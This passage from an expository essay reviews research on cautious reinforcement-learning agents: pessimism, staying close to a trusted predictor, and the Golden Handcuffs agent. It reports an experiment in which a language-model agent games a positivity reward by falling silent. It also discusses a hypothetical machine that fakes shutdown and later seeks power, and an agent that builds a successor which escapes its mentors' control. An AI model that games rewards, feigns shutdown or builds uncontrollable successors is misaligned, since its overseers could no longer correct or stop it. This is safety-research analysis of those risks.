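*Safety cases for Pessimism* describes how one might train such an agent in practice. An adversary looks for a world-model that fits the data almost as well as the best one but gives the agent low rewards, and the agent learns to act inside that model. Cohen concedes the main drawback, which is that the agent can't act at all if the adversary can find a plausible world-model in which every possible action ends badly.

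Cohen suggests several remedies. A mentor's example can show that some actions are fine, since the adversary's model has to fit that evidence. Designers could also make the agent pessimistic only about certain questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and have it use ordinary probabilities for others, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Or they could find ways to make the harmful models more complex, so that less pessimism would be enough to keep the agent safe.

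Cohen adds that an agent hampered by too much pessimism would fail gracefully. That is true of a laboratory assistant that keeps asking for instructions, but not of a car that stops on a railway crossing and needs a driver at once. Cohen and Hutter themselves cite a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible case did more harm than good.

### Staying close to a predictor

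A simpler way to make an agent cautious is to keep it close to a trusted policy. Developers often do this with language models. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further for reward, with a penalty for straying from the base model. The penalty is usually relative entropy, which Hansen and Sargent use to restrain the imagined opponent rather than the agent.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted person. In a new situation, a careful predictor can't rule out actions the person would never take, so it gives them a small probability. An agent seeking reward can exploit those possibilities. If the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the person will fall silent for good, switching to silence adds about 6.9 nats of relative entropy, and staying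 silent adds no more.

Their theorem limits the total penalty for such a switch. After any unprecedented event, the agent can follow a plan with almost the highest possible value, and the limit on the penalty depends on the length of the program needed to describe the agent's goal, the event and one further number. The goal of maximizing reward takes a very short program to describe. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and it does so extremely slowly.

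Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum, and the agent learned to say nothing because the student then said nothing back. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better in 85 per cent of comparisons with an agent allowed to diverge from the base model by 10 nats per conversation, and in 89 per cent with one allowed 20. The experiment confirms that an agent can steer a predictor into simple behaviour that few teachers would show, while diverging little from the base model. It doesn't test the claim that the most rewarding plans are usually simple, and the harm was mild.

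Their proposed remedy is to make the agent pessimistic about the mentor's behaviour. The agent keeps the most probable models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while another gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C. These add up to 0.8, so the agent asks for help with probability 0.2.

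If the true model of the mentor is among those the learner keeps, the pessimistic probability of an action, which is the minimum across those models, never exceeds the true one. An agent that stays within a given distance of the pessimistic policy therefore also stays within that distance of the mentor, and it will never do anything the mentor would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent needs less help over time, but nobody has found a practical way to compute the policy, and staying so close to people's behavior could also stop the agent from doing much better than they do. Because the minimum covers only what the mentor might do, the agent will also copy a mentor's carelessness.

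### Caution without a minimum

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar behaviour without maxmin, from a best-guess agent whose single model is an average of all its world-models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once the agent has earned high rewards for a while, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

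If the agent thinks a new situation will bring $-L$ forever with probability $q$, its expected value is at most

$$(1-q)-qL = 1-(L+1)\,q.$$

A mentor takes over whenever the best value the agent can expect is $-1$ or less. This always happens once $q$, the chance of permanent disaster, reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 0.2 per cent when $L=999$. The agent also hands over at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn from its mentors.

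Their capability theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that real rewards are never negative. Under these assumptions, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps, so the fraction of such steps approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter's theorem gave no such rate. Even so, with the theorem's schedule and rewards that lose 1 per cent of their weight per step, mentors would still be in charge about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

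The safety theorem is again about events that have never happened. If a program of length $K(E)$ can check for an event, the agent will never cause it before a mentor does, provided that

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for some constant $C$. Each additional bit needed to describe the event doubles the necessary $L$. This guarantee is certain, whereas the one from 2020 held only with high probability, but it requires an ideal prior over all computable worlds that no real machine could use.

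The Golden Handcuffs agent differs most clearly from a maxmin agent when the possible gain is large. Suppose it earns 0.1 per step and could try something that would earn 1, with a 0.05 per cent chance of losing 999 per step forever. The expected value is 0.5 per step, so it tries. A maxmin agent with the disaster in its model set would refuse, however large the gain or unlikely the disaster. If the Golden Handcuffs agent already earned 0.9, it would refuse too. Its designers have to choose the size of the imaginary loss, $L$, and if $L$ is large enough, very unlikely disasters decide almost everything, as they do when $\beta$ is close to 1.

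Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent avoids good surprises along with bad ones, so it can't be the first to achieve something beyond its mentors' abilities. A mentor may also have to take over in a position it would never have got into itself.

The agent usually plans as if no mentor will overrule it, so it has no direct reason to resist being overruled. Ebtekar and Cohen compare it with a machine that plans as if its off switch did nothing. If that machine learned that its operators would scrap it for failing to stop, it might pretend to shut down when they pressed the switch and later seek power to protect itself. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be safer because it hands over control when its own expectations are low. But it might build a successor that doesn't hand over control, and a mentor who then took over from the original agent could be unable to stop the new one.
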